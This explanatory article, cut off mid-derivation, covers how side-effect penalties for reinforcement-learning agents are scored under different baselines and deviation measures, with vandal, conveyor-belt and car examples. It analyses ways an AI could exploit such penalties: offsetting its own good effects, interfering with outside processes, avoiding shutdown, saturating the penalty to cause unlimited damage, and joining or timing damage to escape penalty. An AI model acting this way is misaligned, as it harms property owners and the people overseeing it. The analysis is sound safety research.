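# How AI side-effect penalties score harm already under way: initial-state, stepwise-inaction and inaction-rollout baselines

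## What is compared when an AI is penalised for side effects?

A side-effect penalty is a deduction from an AI system's reward for changes to the world that its task does not call for. Researchers also call it an impact measure or an impact regulariser. It is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system (the "agent") learns, mostly by trial and error, to collect as much numerical reward as it can. People who write these rewards tend to overlook the task's surroundings. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase in its way, because breaking the vase does not reduce its reward. Nobody could list everything in the room that the robot should leave intact, so the penalty applies to disturbance in general.

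To penalise an AI for disturbing the world, a designer has to decide what the undisturbed world looks like. This reference point is called the baseline. The choice hardly matters in a room where only the robot can change anything, because the room before the robot came, the room without the robot and the room with the robot standing still are all the same. These baselines can differ when something else is changing the room. If a vandal is already swinging at a vase, or a fire is creeping towards it, the vase may be intact in one baseline and broken in another, so the AI's penalty depends on which one the designer picked. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, divides the design problem into three parts: a default world to compare with, a measure of how far the actual world is from it, and a model that predicts what an action will do.

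### The penalised reward

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, which describes the whole environment, vases and vandals included. The AI takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and the world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. One of the available actions is the noop, the action of doing nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give it a precise sense: a noop has the same effect as switching the AI off for that one step, while everything else in the environment carries on. Their penalised reward is

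$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the actual state after the action, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state for the same moment, and $d$ is the deviation measure, a rule that turns the difference between the two into a number. The factor $\beta$ sets how much each unit of deviation is penalised.

A penalty, unlike a ban, lets an AI cause a side effect when the reward is large enough. Krakovna and colleagues compare a robot that could save a second or two by walking through a vase with a robot whose task is to make an omelette. Both would break something irreversibly. A ban on irreversible change would prevent the omelette however large the reward for making it. With a well-chosen $\beta$, the penalty exceeds the small gain from the short cut but not the large reward for the omelette. Choosing $\beta$ is a separate problem. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues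 tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept whichever performed best.

The formula's structure predates the reinforcement-learning version. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the AI's objective as $U = u - \mu R$, with $u$ for the task, $R$ for the impact and $\mu$ for the weight. They wanted $u$ to have an upper limit and $R$ to have none, so that no success at the task could outweigh unlimited impact. Recent work keeps this structure: *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines utility as the outcome minus $\beta$ times a harm rate, which compares the chosen action with a reference action. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) sums up the side-effects literature as penalising deviation from a baseline in which, often, the agent takes no action. It adds that such a baseline measures the agent's impact, not how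 well it performs.

### Three baselines

The simplest choice is the initial-state (or starting-state) baseline, $s'_t = s_0$, which compares the present with the world as it was when the AI started. Methods for safe exploration already used something like it when they rewarded an agent for remaining able to return to where it began. Its weakness is that it also penalises changes the AI did not cause. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, point out that it can penalise even the moving hands of a clock. To lower its penalty, an AI may try to stop processes it did not start, which is called interference.

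The initial inaction baseline compares the present with the world as it would be now if the AI had done nothing since the start. It is written $s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$, where the number in brackets marks the step from which the AI takes only noops. The idea goes back to Armstrong and Levinstein, who used a slightly different alternative, a world in which nobody ever successfully turned the AI on. To give that alternative a real probability, they imagined the start signal passing through a wire that crosses an unstable gas, with a tiny chance that the gas interrupts it. Later papers replaced the AI that never starts with one that starts and then always takes the noop. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that the two can differ because an agent's presence can influence its environment. For example, a vandal may behave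 differently in an empty room than in a room with a motionless robot.

This baseline includes changes that would happen without the AI, so the AI isn't penalised for clocks ticking or storms. But it is still penalised for the effects of its own past actions. Turner and colleagues describe a robot rewarded for rescuing wrongly discarded items. After it saves a vase and collects the reward, it is penalised at every step because the vase would be gone if it had done nothing. It can minimise the penalty by throwing the vase away after all. This is offsetting, in which the AI undoes its own effect, even a good one, to return to the baseline.

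To avoid this, Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, $s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$. It compares the result of the AI's last action with the result of a noop at that same step. Both sides of the comparison include the AI's earlier actions, so those actions don't affect the penalty. The AI is therefore penalised for each action only once, when it performs it, and is never penalised for a noop, because the noop would be compared with itself. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a modified form of this baseline when they revised their 2018 paper in 2019. It remains a common choice. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for example, adopts it for the same two reasons.

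To see how the three baselines differ, suppose an AI working in a garden moves a bench, a storm then brings down a tree, and the AI then paints the fence in a single step. At that last step, the initial-state baseline penalises the AI for the bench, the tree and the fence. The initial inaction baseline penalises it for the bench and the fence, but not for the tree, which would have fallen anyway. The stepwise inaction baseline penalises it only for the fence, because the penalty for the bench came when the AI moved it.

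Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline as an assumption about where the value in the world comes from. A designer who uses the initial state as the baseline trusts that people had already arranged things well when the AI arrived. A designer who uses the initial inaction baseline trusts the processes that were running at that time. The stepwise inaction baseline allows for people and processes that keep adjusting to what the AI does.

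*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) states that the baseline represents what happens by default, which may include bad outcomes. The AI does not cause those outcomes, so the baseline is used to filter them out of its side effects. Lindner and colleagues set a stricter standard, holding that a baseline should represent a safe policy. Doing nothing is sometimes unsafe, since a driver who does nothing on a motorway crashes. The two views differ most when harm is already under way. A vase broken by a vandal, for example, is part of the default in the first sense but is not a safe outcome.

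### Two uses of "inaction rollout"

An inaction rollout is the sequence of states that follows from some starting point if the AI takes only noops. The papers use the phrase for two starting points. A rollout from $s_0$ is the history of the world as it would have gone without any action by the AI, and its state at step $t$ is the initial inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues use the phrase this way when they explain that some of their agents put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt because the vase falls off the belt "in the inaction rollout". A rollout can also start from the present state, in which case it is a forecast of what will happen if the AI does nothing further. Designers add inaction rollouts of this second kind to the stepwise baseline. It is better to reserve the name for this kind, because the do-nothing history already has its own name.

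The stepwise baseline needs the forecast because it covers only one step. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which the AI puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and two steps later the vase falls off the end and breaks.

Immediately after the action, the vase is on the belt in the actual world and beside it in the baseline. It is intact in both, so there is no breakage to penalise. At the next step the AI does nothing. The baseline for that step starts from the state the AI has just produced, with the vase already on the belt, so the two worlds are now identical. One step later the vase breaks in both, so the AI is never penalised for breaking it.

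Inaction rollouts fix this by extending both sides of the comparison into the future. One rollout starts from the actual state after the action and the other from the state a noop would have produced. The vase falls in the first and stays beside the belt in the second, so the AI receives the penalty for the breakage when it puts the vase down. The blog post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes one side as the agent's action followed by $k$ noops. On the other side, a noop replaces the action.

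The forecast assumes that the AI does nothing after its present action, which is often false. Lindner and colleagues object that an AI that jumps cannot plan its landing in such a rollout. They suggest forecasting with other policies, such as the one the AI is actually following. The main papers use noops (actions that do nothing), and their results depend on that choice.

### Deviation measures

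The deviation measure determines how large the penalty is for the difference between the two states. The main proposals compare what the AI could still do from each state, because any action moves a great many atoms and counting every physical difference would be useless.

They start from reachability. The reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ is

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

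where $\pi$ is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the AI needs to get from $x$ to $y$ under that policy, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor no greater than 1. A state the AI can never reach scores 0, and the state it is already in scores 1. With $\gamma_r$ below 1, distant states score less than near ones. With $\gamma_r = 1$ the length of the trip is irrelevant, and reachability is simply the highest probability of ever getting there.

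Unreachability is the most direct measure built on this. It charges for the difficulty of getting from the actual state back to the baseline state:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

Krakovna and colleagues show what is wrong with it. Any irreversible change brings the charge to its maximum of 1, so breaking a hundred vases costs the same as breaking one, and an AI whose task forces it to do one irreversible thing has no reason to avoid the next. They proposed relative reachability as the remedy. It averages, over all states, how much harder each has become to reach:

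$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{y} \max\big(0,\, R(s'_t; y) - R(s_t; y)\big)$$

where $y$ runs over all the states and $M$ is their number.

Suppose a toy world has two vases, each either intact or broken beyond repair, and an AI that can break them. This gives four possible states. With no discounting, the AI can reach all four while both vases are intact. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty relative to a baseline with both intact is 2/4, or 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach only its current state, and the penalty is 0.75. Unreachability would give a penalty of 1 in either case.

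Attainable utility, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for things someone might later want the AI to do, and the measure registers how far the AI's ability to achieve them has changed. In the averaged form that Krakovna and colleagues use,

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{r} \left| V_r(s_t) - V_r(s'_t) \right|$$

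where $r$ runs over the $G$ auxiliary rewards and $V_r(s)$ is the most discounted reward of kind $r$ that the AI could collect starting from $s$. Turner and colleagues had a practical reason for caring about this. If the designers later find that they wrote the wrong reward and correct it, the AI should still be in a position to pursue the right one. The auxiliary goals need not include that right one. In the experiments the program drew them at random, thirty by default, and in one sweep of the settings as few as five were enough.

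The original version of the formula has the stepwise baseline built in. It uses $Q_r(s, a)$, the most auxiliary reward $r$ that the AI can still collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. The penalty for $a$ is the sum of $|Q_r(s,a) - Q_r(s,\varnothing)|$ over the auxiliary rewards, where $\varnothing$ is the noop. The program typically divides this sum by the sum of the $Q_r(s,\varnothing)$ so that the scale of the auxiliary rewards does not matter. Krakovna and colleagues separated the baseline from the measure, which makes it possible to combine either measure with any of the three baselines.

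Their general form covers both measures:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

The index $x$ runs over sources of value (states to reach, or goals to achieve), $w_x$ is a weight, and $f$ determines whether gains are penalised. The truncated difference, $f(z) = \max(z, 0)$, penalises only losses relative to the baseline, while the absolute difference, $f(z) = |z|$, penalises gains as well. In the toy world, suppose the baseline contains one broken vase and the actual world none. The truncated penalty is 0, because the AI can reach everything it could have reached from the baseline and more. The absolute penalty is 0.5, the same as for breaking a vase. Relative reachability normally uses the truncated difference and attainable utility the absolute one, but either measure can use either difference, and Krakovna and colleagues tested all four combinations.

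Turner and colleagues use the example of shutdown to argue for penalising an AI's gains in ability as well as its losses. Suppose that people are about to switch the AI off and that doing nothing would let them. An AI that is off can achieve nothing, so an AI that avoids being switched off becomes far more capable than its baseline. An absolute measure penalises this gain heavily, while a truncated one doesn't penalise it at all. But Krakovna and colleagues note that an absolute measure also discourages desirable changes more than a truncated one does. Rescuing something that was about to break is one such change.

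Both measures are awkward to compute by hand, so a simpler quantity is useful for reasoning about vases. Let $v = 1$ while a vase is intact and $v = 0$ afterwards, and treat each vase as one source of value with a weight of 1. Losing one vase then counts 1 and losing two counts 2. This is close to attainable utility with one auxiliary goal per vase, rescaled. Unlike $v$, the real measures also depend on where the AI is standing and how long a trip would take, and under relative reachability the second vase adds less than the first (0.25 after 0.5 in the toy world). Also, $v$ falls at the moment of the blow, whereas attainable utility may fall earlier, as soon as the AI can no longer prevent the blow. But $v$ still captures which thing is lost and for how long, the two features that matter most here.

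### Comparing two futures

With the stepwise baseline, each action yields two inaction rollouts, and there is more than one way to turn two sequences into a charge. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later step. In their experiments, the planning agents predict the auxiliary values after taking the action and then noops until time step 9, and set these against the values at the same step of the all-noop rollout. In general, for a comparison $k$ steps ahead,

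$$\sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'^{(t)}_{t+k}) - V_x(s^{(t)}_{t+k})\big)$$

This is easy to compute, but Krakovna and colleagues object that it misses any delayed effect that occurs after step $t+k$. It also misses any difference that appears earlier but is gone by that step.

Their own version covers every later step. They first define the rollout value of a state $\tilde{s}_t$, which can be either the actual state or the baseline state:

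$$RV_x(\tilde{s}_t) = \sum_{k \geq 0} c_k\, V_x(\tilde{s}^{(t)}_{t+k}), \qquad c_k = \gamma^k (1-\gamma)$$

This is a weighted average of the value at each future step. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1. The charge is then

$$\sum_x w_x\, f\big(RV_x(s'_t) - RV_x(s_t)\big)$$

For unreachability, the corresponding formula takes the reachability of one rollout's state from the other's at each future step, forms the same weighted average, and subtracts it from 1. It is safer to implement the sums, because the paper's recursive formula for the rollout value contains a stray factor and does not reproduce the sum. The correct recursion is $1-\gamma$ times the value of the present state plus $\gamma$ times the rollout value of the state a noop leads to.

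The penalty formula averages over time and then applies $f$, separately for each source of value. A vase that is worse off for some steps and better off for others can therefore average out to no change, and the truncation acts only on that average.

Both versions can be applied to the belt example using $v$. The vase that the AI has put on the belt is intact at $k = 0$ and $k = 1$ and broken from $k = 2$ onwards, while in the baseline rollout it survives. The single-step comparison gives a penalty of 0 if the designer looks one step ahead and 1 if she looks two or more. The discounted sum gives $(1-\gamma)(\gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots) = \gamma^2$, which is about 0.98 for $\gamma = 0.99$. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the penalty is therefore close to 1 and falls slightly with each extra step before the vase breaks.

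Attainable utility also needs inaction rollouts, even though $V_r$ already covers future steps, because $V_r$ assumes that the AI will do its best for goal $r$ from the next step on. Turner and colleagues give an example with an off-switch that the AI can disable at either of two steps, and a single auxiliary goal with a reward of 1 for every step the AI stays on. If the AI disables the switch at the first step, the difference in a one-step comparison is only 1, because after a noop the AI could still disable the switch at the second. Compared with actually being off, the difference is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 that they used. Similarly, if the AI could still take the vase off the belt, a one-step comparison shows very little loss. Rolling both worlds forward with noops stops the comparison from counting a rescue that the AI never carries out.

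### A vandal and two vases

A room contains two vases. A vandal is going to break the first, and nobody threatens the second. He is certain to strike and takes no notice of the AI. Step 0 is the state that results from the AI's present action. If the AI does nothing, the first vase is intact from step 0 to step $n-1$ and broken from step $n$ on, where $n$ is the lead time. The AI has five options.

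| Act | What the AI does now | First vase | Second vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand by | Takes the noop | Intact for $n$ steps, then broken | Intact |
| Join in | Strikes the first vase together with the vandal ($n = 0$) | Broken at once, with or without the AI | Intact |
| Speed up | Breaks the first vase before the vandal can ($n \geq 1$) | Broken at once, $n$ steps early | Intact |
| Add | Breaks the second vase | Intact for $n$ steps, then broken | Broken at once |
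| Stop | Holds the vandal back | Intact | Intact |

Joining in, speeding up and adding to damage differ in lead time, meaning how long the object would have lasted if the AI hadn't broken it. The lead time is zero when the AI joins in, and finite when it speeds the damage up, whether it is one step or a million. When the AI adds damage by breaking the second vase, the lead time is infinite, because that vase would have lasted indefinitely. The same hammer blow can therefore be any of the three, depending on what would have happened otherwise, and a penalty can distinguish them only as well as its baseline does.

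### The total and the extra charge

Standing by is one of the five options because the AI always has it, and because a penalty influences behaviour only through differences between options. Let $D(a)$ be the penalty that follows from an act $a$, and $D(\varnothing)$ the penalty that follows from standing by. Leaving aside any later rewards, the AI prefers $a$ to standing by only if

$$r(a) - r(\varnothing) > \beta\,\big[D(a) - D(\varnothing)\big]$$

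The bracketed expression is the extra penalty, and anything that appears in both of its terms cancels. Suppose the AI is penalised 5 for old damage it cannot change, so that doing nothing has a penalty of 5 and breaking a vase has a penalty of 6. The AI will behave exactly as it would if the two penalties were 0 and 1.

In an extreme case tested by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt in a small simulated restaurant carries a dish of sushi towards a customer who will eat it. The AI cannot return to the initial state whatever it does, so the penalty, which measures how unreachable that state is, stays at its maximum of 1. The researchers found that the AI interfered with the sushi no more under this penalty than with no penalty. The penalty gave the AI no reason to interfere, because no action could lower it.

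The cancellation holds only between courses of action that last equally long. *IncentRL* (2026) observes that a constant penalty applied until the episode ends can favour ending the episode early. An AI penalised 1 per step whatever it does can halve its total penalty by finishing in five steps instead of ten. All five options in the room with the two vases therefore have to run for the same length of time.

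An extra charge can also be negative, in which case the penalty itself rewards the AI for acting. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues turns this into a formal test for interference. The test sets the task reward to zero, leaving only the side-effect term, and checks whether any policy scores better than the default one. If one does, the AI has an incentive to interfere. In a room where its task gives it no reason to touch anything, such an incentive means that some act has a negative extra charge.

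With the stepwise inaction baseline, the total penalty at each step equals the extra penalty for acting rather than doing nothing, because doing nothing is never penalised. The same is true of the initial inaction baseline as long as the AI has not yet acted. It is not true in general of the initial-state baseline, which also penalises changes the AI did not cause.

The baselines also differ in how often they penalise a deviation. The first two penalise it at every step for as long as it lasts, whereas the stepwise baseline penalises it once, so the raw penalties are hard to compare. For a single act, they can be converted exactly. Suppose that the AI acts at the first step and takes only noops afterwards, and that for each vase the difference from the do-nothing world never changes sign. The initial inaction baseline then gives a penalty of $f(v' - v)$ at every step, where $v'$ is the value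 in the baseline, and the discounted total is the sum of $\gamma^k f(v'_k - v_k)$ over all $k$. The stepwise baseline with Krakovna's discounted rollouts gives a single penalty of exactly $1-\gamma$ times that total. A designer can absorb this constant factor into $\beta$, so the two baselines agree when the AI acts only once, at the first step. They differ when the AI has acted before or will act again, because the initial inaction baseline keeps penalising old differences until the AI undoes them, while the stepwise baseline starts from the world as the AI has left it.

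## Is the AI charged for joining in damage that would have happened anyway?

Suppose the vandal's hammer is about to land on the first vase, and the AI hits the same vase in the same time step, so the lead time $n$ is zero. The damage is overdetermined, meaning that either blow alone would have been enough to break the vase.

The extra charge for joining in is zero under all three baselines. The penalty $d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$ depends on the AI's action only through the state that results, and striking the vase results in the same state as standing by: one broken vase and one intact one. Whatever baseline state the designer puts in the second place, the two acts get the same penalty, so

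$$D(\text{join in}) - D(\varnothing) = 0$$

The total penalty does depend on the baseline. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the first vase is broken in the baseline state too, so the penalty measures a state's deviation from itself, which is zero under unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. The initial inaction baseline also gives zero if the AI has not acted before. If it has acted, any penalty left over from its earlier actions applies whether or not it strikes. Inaction rollouts make no difference, because they extend two identical states with the same noops.

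The initial-state baseline compares the current room with one in which the first vase was intact. If each vase counts as 1, the total penalty is 1 at every step from the blow onwards. An AI that only watches is also penalized in full for the vandal's damage, so the penalty gives it no reason not to take part.

In *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, the first version of their paper, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wanted a penalty to apply to the agent's effects and not to events in the environment. When an AI breaks a vase that was going to break anyway, the damage fits both categories. An inaction baseline counts anything that would also have happened without the AI as an environment event, even if the AI caused it.

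Whether two states are "the same" depends on how much of the world the state describes. In a gridworld (a small simulated world of square cells), an AI that strikes may end up in a different cell from one that stands by. Because the measures depend on what the AI can reach from its cell, it may get a small penalty for moving, as it would if it swung at empty air. The original attainable-utility formula could also penalize joining in, because Turner and colleagues let an auxiliary reward depend on the action as well as the state. For example, the reward could fall by 1 whenever the AI swung a hammer. But the rewards in their experiments depended on the state alone, and in that case $Q_r(s, \text{strike})$ equals $Q_r(s, \varnothing)$.

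Newer proposals contain the same exemption. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which sets out a way of pricing AI agents' actions as an insurer would, counts an action as having a side effect only if it changes the probabilities for some external component, such as a ledger or a database, compared with a null action, and the agent cannot reverse the change freely and at once. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's record at the same step as a scheduled clean-up job would. The record disappears either way, so the deletion would not count. It could count if the external components included a log of who deleted what. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* measures an action's effect by subtracting the estimated value of doing nothing from the estimated value of the action. If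 the estimates are right, the two values are equal when the agent joins in damage that would have happened anyway, so the measured effect is zero.

These results come from arithmetic, and the early experiments do not test them. The five gridworlds that Turner and colleagues used include a pacing human whom the agent can bump into and a vase moving towards the end of a conveyor belt, but the agent and another cause never destroy the same thing at the same moment.

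If the vandal is also an AI with the same penalty, the two can break the vase together without either being penalised. Each AI's inaction baseline leaves the other one acting, so the vase breaks in both baselines. Suppose each AI gets a small reward for striking, worth less than the penalty for one vase. If one AI is going to strike, the other can strike too and collect the reward without a penalty, so both strike. If one is going to hold back, the other would incur a penalty larger than its reward by striking, so both hold back. Both outcomes are stable, and the penalty does not favour the one in which the vase survives.

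### Adding to the damage

The AI gets no penalty for joining in because nothing more is lost. If it instead breaks the second vase while the vandal breaks the first, most combinations of baseline and measure penalize the further loss. The table gives the penalties in the two-vase toy world at the step when the blow is struck, without discounting and for an AI that has not acted before.

| Deviation measure | Baseline | Stand by | Join in | Add | Extra charge for adding |
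|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per vase | Initial state | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| One unit per vase | Either inaction baseline | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | Initial state | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Relative reachability | Either inaction baseline | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Unreachability | Initial state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unreachability | Either inaction baseline | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

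Discounted inaction rollouts would not change the figures for the stepwise baseline, because every difference here is permanent.

The exception is unreachability with the initial-state baseline. Once the vandal has broken the first vase, the penalty is already at its maximum of 1, even though the AI did nothing to cause this. From then on, the AI can do any amount of damage without raising the penalty.

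Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated saturation in a setting without a vandal. An agent had to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. It could push the box down into a corner, where it would be stuck for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. After either push, the agent and the box could not both return to their starting positions. A penalty for being unable to return to the start was therefore at its maximum either way, and no value of $\beta$ made the agent take the longer route. On the researchers' hidden measure of safe performance, the longer route scored 43 and the shorter one scored 35. With a relative reachability penalty, the agent scored 43 for values of $\beta$ between 0.05 and 2.

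A post on the later experiments, *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, reports that unreachability led to the cornered box with every baseline, and concludes that the choice of baseline cannot correct this fault. That is true when the AI itself saturates the penalty, but an inaction baseline does remove saturation caused by a vandal. The vase the vandal broke is then part of the baseline, so the penalty starts from 0 and breaking a second vase adds the full 1. With the initial inaction baseline, the penalty is now at its maximum, so breaking a third vase adds nothing. With the stepwise baseline, the penalty starts from 0 again at the next step, so breaking a third vase adds another 1, although breaking five vases in a single swing still adds no more than breaking one.

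Relative reachability has a milder form of the same weakness, and here an inaction baseline does not help. Take a room with $N$ vases, each intact or broken beyond repair. With $k$ of them broken, the AI can reach $2^{N-k}$ of the $2^N$ possible states. Breaking one more halves that number, so the extra charge is

$$\frac{2^{N-k} - 2^{N-k-1}}{2^N} = 2^{-(k+1)}$$

This holds for all three baselines. Breaking the first vase in an undamaged room adds 0.5 to the penalty. If a fire is destroying ten vases and the AI destroys an eleventh, that adds 1/2048, or about 0.0005. With $\beta = 10$, a reward of 1 would not be enough to make the AI break the first vase, but it would be far more than enough for the eleventh. If a designer tuned $\beta$ in an undamaged room, the penalty would therefore give very little protection during a fire.

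Attainable utility with one auxiliary goal per vase avoids this and gives 1 in both cases. Randomly drawn auxiliary rewards can reverse the bias. Suppose there are exactly eleven vases, each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the AI can move to the reachable state with the highest reward and stay there. With $m$ reachable states, the highest reward is $m/(m+1)$ on average. Breaking the first vase cuts $m$ from 2,048 to 1,024 and lowers this average by about 0.0005 per step, while breaking the last cuts $m$ from 2 to 1 and lowers it by about 0.17. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by how much people care about them, perhaps using human feedback. Such weights could correct the bias in relative reachability, but somebody would have to supply them for damaged rooms as well as tidy ones.

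### How closely the damage has to match

If an AI isn't penalized for joining in damage that would have happened anyway, it might try to pass off its own extra damage as inevitable. Turner considered this in 2018, using the example of a large asteroid that is going to strike the Earth. His penalty at the time counted separate effects on identifiable objects. At each step, the AI simulated its plan with and without that step's action, and was penalized for any effect that appeared only with the action and also occurred in the final outcome. Turner argued that the AI could use the asteroid to avoid the penalty only by having the same effect, in the same way, on the same objects and at the same time step. Assuming the AI predicts everything perfectly, he concluded that it has no incentive to cause extra damage on the ground that the damage would "happen anyways".

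The conditions also apply to relative reachability and attainable utility, though how strict they are depends on what the designer chose to measure, including which objects. Suppose the vandal was going to break vase A. The AI breaks A, and the vandal, seeing this, breaks B instead in the same step. Only A would have been broken if the AI had done nothing, so both inaction baselines penalize the AI for B, which it never touched, but not for A, which it broke.

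Now suppose the AI breaks B and the vandal, content with one broken vase, leaves A alone. The amount of damage is the same as in the baseline, but a different vase is broken. If each vase counts as one unit, the truncated penalty is 1, for the loss of B, and the absolute penalty is 2, because the survival of A is also a departure from the baseline. If the designer instead measured only the number of intact vases, both penalties would be zero. A condition about "the same objects" therefore affects the penalty only if the measure tracks each object separately.

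Similarly, the penalty can depend on how the damage is done. If the vandal would have cracked the vase and the AI crushes it to powder, a measure with one goal per vase gives no penalty, since the vase is lost either way. Relative reachability may give a small penalty if it lists a cracked vase and a crushed one as separate states, because the AI can no longer reach the cracked one.

The timing condition depends on the length of a step. If a step lasts a second, the AI must break the vase in the same second the vandal would have. If a step lasts a day, the AI can break the vase in the morning, before the vandal arrives that evening, and the penalty is still zero. With shorter steps, the same act would have a lead time above zero.

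The penalty depends on what would have been broken at that step if the AI had done nothing, so the AI's share of the damage doesn't affect it. Suppose a vandal is about to smash ten window panes in one step. The AI smashes four and he smashes the other six, so all ten are broken by the end of the step, as they would have been without the AI. The penalty is zero, even though only the AI struck those four panes. It would still be zero if the AI broke all ten while the vandal watched.

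When the AI's help makes a difference, the penalty covers the whole difference, even if the AI contributed only part of the effort. Suppose the vandal is pushing a heavy statue and the AI adds a light push. If his push alone would have toppled the statue at that step, the AI gets no penalty, and it would get none even if it pushed nine times as hard as he did. But if his push would have fallen just short, the AI is penalized for the entire statue.

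A fire can show both results. Suppose ten vases are about to burn, the AI adds fuel, and eleven burn. The fuel may help burn all eleven, but ten would have burned even if the AI had done nothing. If each vase counts as one unit, the penalty under either inaction baseline is 1, for the eleventh vase. Under the initial-state baseline the total penalty is 11, but 10 of that would have applied anyway, so adding fuel again increases the penalty by 1. If the eleventh vase catches fire only later, the stepwise baseline needs rollouts to detect the loss, as with the vase on the belt. In this example, Turner is right that an AI cannot add to a disaster without being penalized, provided that the measure is not saturated and the forecast is good.

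### Coffee in a car that never crashes

Krakovna and colleagues admit that an agent with an inaction baseline gets no penalty for side effects that would also occur by default. Their example is an AI driving a car on a winding road. If the AI did nothing (the noop action), the car would crash, so the AI gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it.

The crash has the same role here as the vandal, except that it never happens, because the AI keeps steering. The vandal does strike, so the vase's owner ends up no worse off for the AI's blow. Here the car arrives safely with coffee all over the seats, and the penalty is zero because the comparison is with a wreck. None of Turner's conditions prevents this, because they ensure that the AI's damage matches something in the baseline, but not that the damage in the baseline ever occurs.

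With the initial inaction baseline, the exemption can last for the whole journey. In the baseline, the car left the road at the first bend after the AI took over, so from then on the AI can ruin anything in the car that the crash would have destroyed, without penalty. Using absolute differences makes this worse, because the AI is then penalised at every step for keeping the coffee in the cup when the baseline crash would have spilled it. Spilling the coffee removes that part of the penalty, so the AI has a reason to do it. This is offsetting, as with the robot that throws away the vase it has rescued.

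Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty for spilling the coffee depends on whether rollouts are used. Without them, the comparison covers one step, after which the car may still be on the road in both worlds, with the cup upright in one and overturned in the other. The AI then receives the full penalty for the spill. Rollouts extend both worlds by noops until the car crashes in each, so the spill counts only for the moments before the crash and adds almost no penalty.

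The initial-state baseline handles this case best. The cup was full when the AI started, so the AI gets the full extra penalty for spilling it, regardless of what would have happened at the first bend.

Krakovna and colleagues would prefer to replace the noop with a fail-safe policy that smoothly follows the road, but they object that such a policy has to be designed separately for each task. The coffee stays in the cup under that policy, so the AI would be penalized for spilling it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a similar reference point from a 2021 blog post by Kosoy, an agent that hands every decision to a human. Kosoy proposed it for judging how well an agent performs. Used as a baseline for side effects, it would penalize the AI for the spill if a human driver would have kept the coffee in the cup. Under either baseline, the AI would be penalized for helping the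 vandal break the vase only if the fail-safe policy or the human would have stopped him. If they would have carried on with their own task, the vase is broken in the baseline too, and the AI gets no penalty for joining in.

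## Is the AI charged for making the damage come sooner?

Joining in adds no penalty because the vase would have broken at that step anyway. If the AI breaks the vase while the vandal is still crossing the room, the vase breaks $n$ steps sooner than it would have. The penalty for this depends on which moments are compared. Neither Krakovna and colleagues nor Turner and colleagues work out this case, so the penalties below are an original derivation from their formulas. The derivation counts each vase as one unit and assumes the AI has not acted before.

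### One blow, $n$ steps early

Let step 0 be the moment just after the AI breaks the vase. In the actual world, the vase stays broken, so $v_k = 0$ from step 0 on. In the world where the AI did nothing, the vase breaks at step $n$, so $v'_k = 1$ for steps 0 to $n-1$ and $v'_k = 0$ from step $n$ on. The two worlds therefore differ for exactly the first $n$ steps.

The stepwise baseline without rollouts compares them only at step 0. The difference there is 1 for every $n \geq 1$, so the penalty is 1 no matter how soon the vandal would have broken the vase. Breaking the second vase, which nobody threatens, gets the same penalty.

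A comparison at a single step, $k$ steps ahead, has a sharp cut-off. If $n \leq k$, the vandal has already struck by that step, so the vase is broken in both worlds and the charge is 0. If $n > k$, the vase is still whole in the baseline and the charge is 1. With $k = 10$, an AI is charged 0 for destroying a vase ten steps early and 1 for destroying it eleven steps early. If the vandal is eleven steps away, the AI can avoid the charge by taking one noop before it breaks the vase.

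With the discounted rollouts of Krakovna and colleagues, every step on which the worlds differ contributes its own weight:

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k = 1-\gamma^n$$

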